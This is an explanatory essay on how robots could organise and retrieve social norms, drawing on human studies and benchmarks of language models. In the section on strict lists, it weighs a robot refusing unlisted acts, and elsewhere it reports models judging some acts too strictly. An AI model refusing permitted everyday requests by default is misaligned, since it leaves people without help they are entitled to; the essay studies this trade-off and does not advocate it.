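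The type of norm matters most for lookup because the robot needs each type at a different point in its planning. A prescription gives the robot a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly the community demands it. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has. A prohibition makes the robot drop a goal if the community forbids the act or one of its consequences.

Malle and colleagues propose that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions of the current context, so that it doesn't have to compare every plan with every prohibition. If a proposed goal matches none of these prescriptions, the robot asks for clarification, for instance by pointing out that the goal isn't among its duties. This is safe but could be tiresome, because most favours aren't part of anyone's duties. A library robot, for example, would have to query a request to pick up a dropped glove.

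Malle and colleagues also want the norms to be explicit. A robot trained only on rewards may behave well, but it can't report which norm it is following or detect that two norms conflict. A robot that only watches people will also have trouble telling norms from wishes. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue at the ice-cream stand and many eat ice cream, but only the queuing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue even though they would all rather order at once. Because of these problems, Malle and colleagues would give a robot a starting set of norms for people to build on, as in their 2020 method.

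This is a good argument for storing explicit norms but a weaker one for organizing them by setting, since a robot could state and compare its norms no matter how it organized them.

### Four designs at their strongest

Looking norms up by setting works best for a robot that moves between a few familiar places. Each place has a short list of norms that the owner can read and correct, and the robot can use the list to decide what to do there before anyone asks. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a working version in which the robot Pepper learned separate norms for each category of scene, using the same kind of interval as the 2017 format.

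Looking norms up by act works best for prohibitions that hold nearly everywhere. One entry under "taking other people's things" covers every library, beach and restaurant, and the robot can find it without knowing what kind of place it is in. But the robot can look up only acts already in its plan. If it plans to mop the floor and leave, checking each step won't turn up the duty to put the mop back, unless somebody filed that duty under mopping.

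AI models do make omissions like this. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave three models everyday tasks in 550 simulated scenes. The models could complete each task with or without following a norm that the instructions didn't mention. In 150 attempts at each of two tasks, no model put a shared tool back after using it or washed the dishes it had eaten from. The models weren't looking norms up, so this doesn't test the design, but a check on proposed acts could easily miss the same duties.

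Using general concerns to work out what is appropriate is most useful for acts and places that nobody has listed. A robot that can predict that a noise will wake someone doesn't need a separate norm for every room where people sleep. It can also recognise exceptions, such as shouting to warn somebody. However, concern for others won't reveal an arbitrary custom. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 50 such customs. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where a red X marks anyone who breaks a hidden norm. It then has to complete tasks without breaking the norm, even though the shortest path always breaks it.

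A robot that asks a language model about each case doesn't have to choose a lookup key, because it can describe the place, the people, the time and the reason for acting. Language models can also estimate Americans' average ratings of everyday acts very accurately. But a model can't take account of facts the robot leaves out, so the robot still has to decide what is relevant.

### What a strict list would cost

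The simplest form of lookup by setting allows the acts on the setting's list and forbids everything else. We can roughly estimate how often such a robot would disagree with people from the permission data of Sarathy and colleagues, whose participants said yes to 97.2% of local acts and 66.1% of nonlocal ones. If the robot's lists contain exactly the local acts, and it faces equal numbers of local and nonlocal acts, it would disagree with 2.8% of the answers about local acts and 66.1% of those about nonlocal acts, or about 34% overall. A robot that allows everything would disagree with 2.8% and 33.9%, or about 18% overall.

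| Share of people's answers the robot disagrees with | Allows only listed acts | Allows everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight scenes | 34% | 18% |
| Library | 22% | 29% |
| Jogging path | 38% | 13% |

In the library, where people accepted only 43% of nonlocal acts, the strict list does better than allowing everything, but it does much worse on the jogging path, where they accepted 75%. A robot that forbade unlisted acts in the library and allowed them on the path would disagree with 17.5% of people's answers across the two places, compared with 30% if it used strict lists in both and 21% if it allowed everything in both. For a place without such data, ratings of situational constraint could help set the default for unlisted acts.

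A single default is crude even in the library. Walking wasn't among the library's local acts, so the strict robot would refuse to walk there, although 91% of people allowed it.

The test also favors the robot that allows everything. Every nonlocal act came from a list of things people may do somewhere, and the researchers used only acts that were physically plausible in the new scene. They didn't ask whether stealing a bag or starting a fire was permitted. If they had added acts that 95% of people would forbid, the two robots would disagree with people equally often once those acts made up about 15% of the test. With any more of them, the strict list would do better.

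Counting disagreements also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Nearly all of the strict robot's mistakes are needless refusals, while all of the other robot's mistakes are acts that somebody considers forbidden. If wrongly acting is more than about twice as bad as wrongly refusing, the strict list does better even on the original test.

Longer lists would reduce these errors, but no list can cover everything a robot might do, so each needs a rule for unlisted acts. The robot could treat them as forbidden, treat them as allowed, ask someone, or use another method to decide. The right choice depends on what could go wrong. A robot can move to another spot without asking, because it can easily move back, but it should check before throwing away papers that someone left on a table.

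### Fetching prescriptions and checking prohibitions

The human data suggest that a robot should look up prescriptions by setting and prohibitions by act. In the listing task, most prescriptions were unique to one scene, but about half of the prohibitions appeared in more than one. Storing prescriptions by setting would therefore create few duplicates, while storing prohibitions that way would create many. The two-process account of the response times also supports looking up prohibitions by act, because it holds that people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the act.

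A robot built this way would fetch a setting's prescriptions when it enters and treat them as goals. It would keep many of its prohibitions in a shared store, filed by act, and check them whenever it proposed an act.

Suppose a robot goes into a library to tell a reader that her taxi has arrived. At the door it looks up the norm of keeping quiet, so it plans to whisper. The reader is wearing headphones, so the robot considers tapping her on the shoulder. It also considers picking up her bag. But its store of norms includes one against touching strangers except in an emergency and another against taking people's belongings without asking, so the robot waves to her and offers to carry the bag.

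The check has to cover consequences too. Opening a window may break no norm, but letting rain in on the books does.

The robot should look up some prohibitions before it proposes the acts they forbid. It could store prohibitions that are specific to one setting with a condition that names the setting. In a dangerous place, it should retrieve them when it enters. Otherwise, it might plan a long procedure in a chemistry laboratory, discover that one step needs a forbidden open flame, and have to start again. Permissions would mostly serve as exceptions, for instance to let people eat in the library's café.

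For acts that its stored norms don't cover, the robot could estimate who would mind, consult a language model, or, when a mistake would be serious, ask a person. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) similarly recommends that agents rely on learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones, because reasoning about ideal norms all the time is demanding. Its experiments didn't test this recommendation, since the simulated agents only learned and followed existing norms.

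Nobody seems to have compared this split design with a robot that fetches all of a setting's norms when it enters. The case for the split design also relies on eight very different scenes. If a robot works in places that are more alike, some prescriptions would belong in a shared store too.

### Whether a machine needs human shortcuts

Computers don't share the limits of human memory. If a robot indexes its prohibitions by act, it can find the entry for "shouting" about as quickly among a million norms as among a hundred, so it could check every act against all of them. The harder problems are considering the many possible plans, predicting their consequences, and recognising "calling across the room" as shouting. Limiting the search to one setting's norms does little to solve these.

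Organising norms as people do would not in itself make a robot easier to predict, because people see only what the robot does. Two robots that held the same norms but indexed them differently would behave identically as long as each found the right ones.

If a robot that looks up norms by setting mistakes a reading room for a common room, it may break several norms at once, but a bystander can see why and correct them all by saying "This is the reading room." People would have much more trouble finding the cause if the robot relied on thousands of unrelated entries, or on a language model whose answers changed with the wording of the question. People also talk about norms in terms of places and acts ("we don't eat in here"), so a robot has to be able to accept corrections and explain itself in those terms. It can do this without copying human memory in other respects.

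### What belongs in the key besides the place

Knowing the setting often isn't enough to apply even a very familiar norm. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) examines the norm against cutting in line. It analyses answers from 301 people, each of whom judged cases at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. The 25 cases differed mainly in the person's reason for cutting. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped a soup spoon and needed another, one wanted to buy a second soda, and one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar.

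The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied gradually from case to case. If people had strictly applied the norm against cutting, they would have rejected nearly every case. A more refined rule, that people may cut if they don't want the line's main service, didn't fit the answers either. Awad and colleagues take the gradual differences as a hint that people weren't following a simple rule. However, each person answered only yes or no, so people following different simple rules could have produced the same pattern.

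The participants also estimated how cutting would affect the person who cut and those who waited, and how well off people would be if everyone in that situation cut. The last estimate correlated most strongly with the judgements. This supports the view that people work from general concerns, although someone who had simply decided that cutting was wrong might have given an estimate to match that decision.

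Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a short paper with the same title, used the place, the reason and these estimates to predict individual judgements correctly about 79% of the time. Other figures in the paper imply that giving the same answer in every case would have been right at most about 58% of the time. One standard machine-learning method was just as accurate as theirs. The short paper doesn't compare their method with a table of the majority's answer for each place and reason, which might have done nearly as well because there are only 25 combinations. The study therefore gives a good reason to include the goal of an act in the key, but it doesn't show that a robot has to calculate everyone's welfare. Calculating welfare would matter more when somebody gave a reason that wasn't in the table.

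The lookup key should also include the robot's role. The restaurant norms from the listing task are for waiters, but a robot may have another role, and people may not expect the same things of a robot as of a person in the same job. Roles also matter when a robot is learning norms. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot watching a classroom without considering roles would conclude that the teacher was breaking the norms.

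What is appropriate in a place can depend on the time and on who else is there. A robot may vacuum an office at night but not during a meeting. Li and colleagues sorted their 50 invented norms by what each depends on, and only 12 depend on location alone. Another 11 depend on how or when the newcomer acts, 16 on where other people are, and 11 on how people share things, such as which group may use a door or whether a seat is free. The researchers chose these numbers, so they don't measure how common each kind is in real life. But a robot that looked up norms by place alone would miss the other three kinds.

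Combining everything into one key would create too many combinations to collect norms for. With 12 settings, 5 roles, 5 goals, 3 times of day and 4 kinds of company, there are 3,600, and most would have the same norms anyway. It makes more sense to look norms up by setting and role, and to attach further conditions only to the norms that need them. For example, the ban on vacuuming could apply only while people are working, without a separate list for each hour of the day.

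### Broad, narrow and uncertain settings

A sushi bar is also a restaurant, so a robot needs the norms of both. It could store each norm at the broadest level where it holds and let narrower settings add to it or override it. Paying the bill would go under restaurants. Permission to eat with one's fingers would go under sushi bars and override the restaurant norm of using cutlery. If eight restaurants shared six prescriptions and each had four of its own, separate lists would need 80 entries, while this arrangement would need 38. It would also be easier to correct, because someone could change a shared norm once instead of eight times.

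The broad level should contain only norms that hold almost everywhere in the category. Customers wait to be seated in many restaurants, but a robot that followed this norm in a burger bar would wait at the door without being seated. A narrower category is worth adding only if it changes what the robot should do. If every branch library in a city has the same rules, the robot can use one list for all of them, with a separate list for a reading room where nobody may talk.

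This arrangement also helps when the robot is unsure where it is. If it can tell that it's in a restaurant but not what kind, it can use the restaurant norms until it learns more. It can also use the shared store of prohibitions, at least those that don't depend on the setting.

If the possible settings have different norms, following the norms of the most likely one can be a mistake. Suppose a robot is 70% sure that it's in a common room, where it can speak normally, and 30% sure that it's in a reading room, where it should whisper. If disturbing readers is ten times as bad as whispering unnecessarily, speaking normally has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and whispering has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the robot should whisper.

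Sometimes no act is safe in every setting the robot might be in. A waiter should clear an empty plate, but a guest at a private dinner perhaps shouldn't. The robot can then wait, look for more evidence or ask. Malle and colleagues suggest reducing the problem in advance by using robots in places with a limited number of contexts, such as nursing homes, and giving them reliable indicators of each context.

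### Letting a language model judge each case

NormAct includes the most direct test of a lookup key. When nobody mentioned norms, the three models reached their goals in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant norm in only 24.7%. Zhao and colleagues then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, several kinds of help.

| Help | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
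| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The database contained more than 150,000 norms, and the lookup key combined the task, the visible objects and the location. Retrieval barely helped, even though this key included more than the setting. The researchers didn't check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so the lookup may have returned the wrong norms, or the model may have failed to use the right ones.

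Describing the relevant facts worked nearly as well as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recognising relevant evidence is a bigger problem than access to general norms. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm was at stake, and some descriptions contained strong hints, such as an instruction to consider whether to enter a private room. The broad reminders are better evidence that the model had already learned many of the norms, because they didn't state the specific rule but still doubled how often the model followed the norms. A robot could therefore query its language model about what one is supposed to do in a place before it starts planning, much as Malle's group asked people in the listing task.

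Retrieved norms seem to help weaker models more than strong ones. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a robot's proposed act was proper in a pictured scene. GPT-5.5 averaged 73.9 out of 100 and people averaged 89.6, with proper and improper acts weighted equally. On the computer-generated scenes, adding documents about social norms raised the score of one weaker model, Doubao, from 60.3 to 69.2, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 72.

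GPT-5.5 was sometimes too permissive and sometimes too strict, judged by the annotators' answers. It approved of a pharmacy robot using its body to block children's hands from dangerous drugs, which the annotators considered too forceful. It also disapproved of closing the bedroom door for a man who was changing with it open. People could reasonably disagree about either case. All the annotators had advanced degrees and a background in AI, so some of these mistakes may only be disagreements with an unusual group of people.

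General knowledge is even less useful when a group has its own norms. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed eight language models 38 group chats in which people followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word or never apologising for obvious mistakes. Each model then wrote the next message. With ordinary instructions, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of the chats on average. They tended to fall back on generic politeness, even though the group had behaved differently in the chat.

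This figure understates how well the models would do in ordinary chats, because the researchers kept only cases where a model that hadn't seen the group's behaviour would break the norm. The language model that scored the replies was also rather strict, accepting 29 of a sample of 100 replies when a human accepted 38.

Telling the models that there might be a local norm raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.5's score hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1's fell. At least two of the models could therefore work out most of the norms but often didn't without that hint.

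LoSoNA also shows that rules attached only to settings can miss differences between groups. Two groups of colleagues may both use a work chat, yet one expects sympathy after bad news and the other expects practical advice. Two care homes may have the same rooms and routines but different customs about who sits where. The robot therefore has to look up norms by the particular group as well as the setting.

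Models also have trouble learning such customs by watching. In NormGym, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its tasks without breaking the hidden norm 55.3% of the time. The best human performance for each norm averaged 88%, so a typical person would probably score lower than 88%. The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly concluded that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw others make 173 moves that contradicted this rule without being penalised, but it dropped the rule only after breaking the real norm itself. Real communities are harder to learn from because people often say nothing when someone breaks a norm.

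GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time when it had to discover the norm and 90.7% of the time when the researchers told it the norm. This is a strong reason for a robot to keep a written store of local norms, even if it leaves most other judgements to a language model. If the residents of a care home always line up along the wall for snacks, a member of staff can tell the robot once so that it doesn't have to discover the norm by breaking it.
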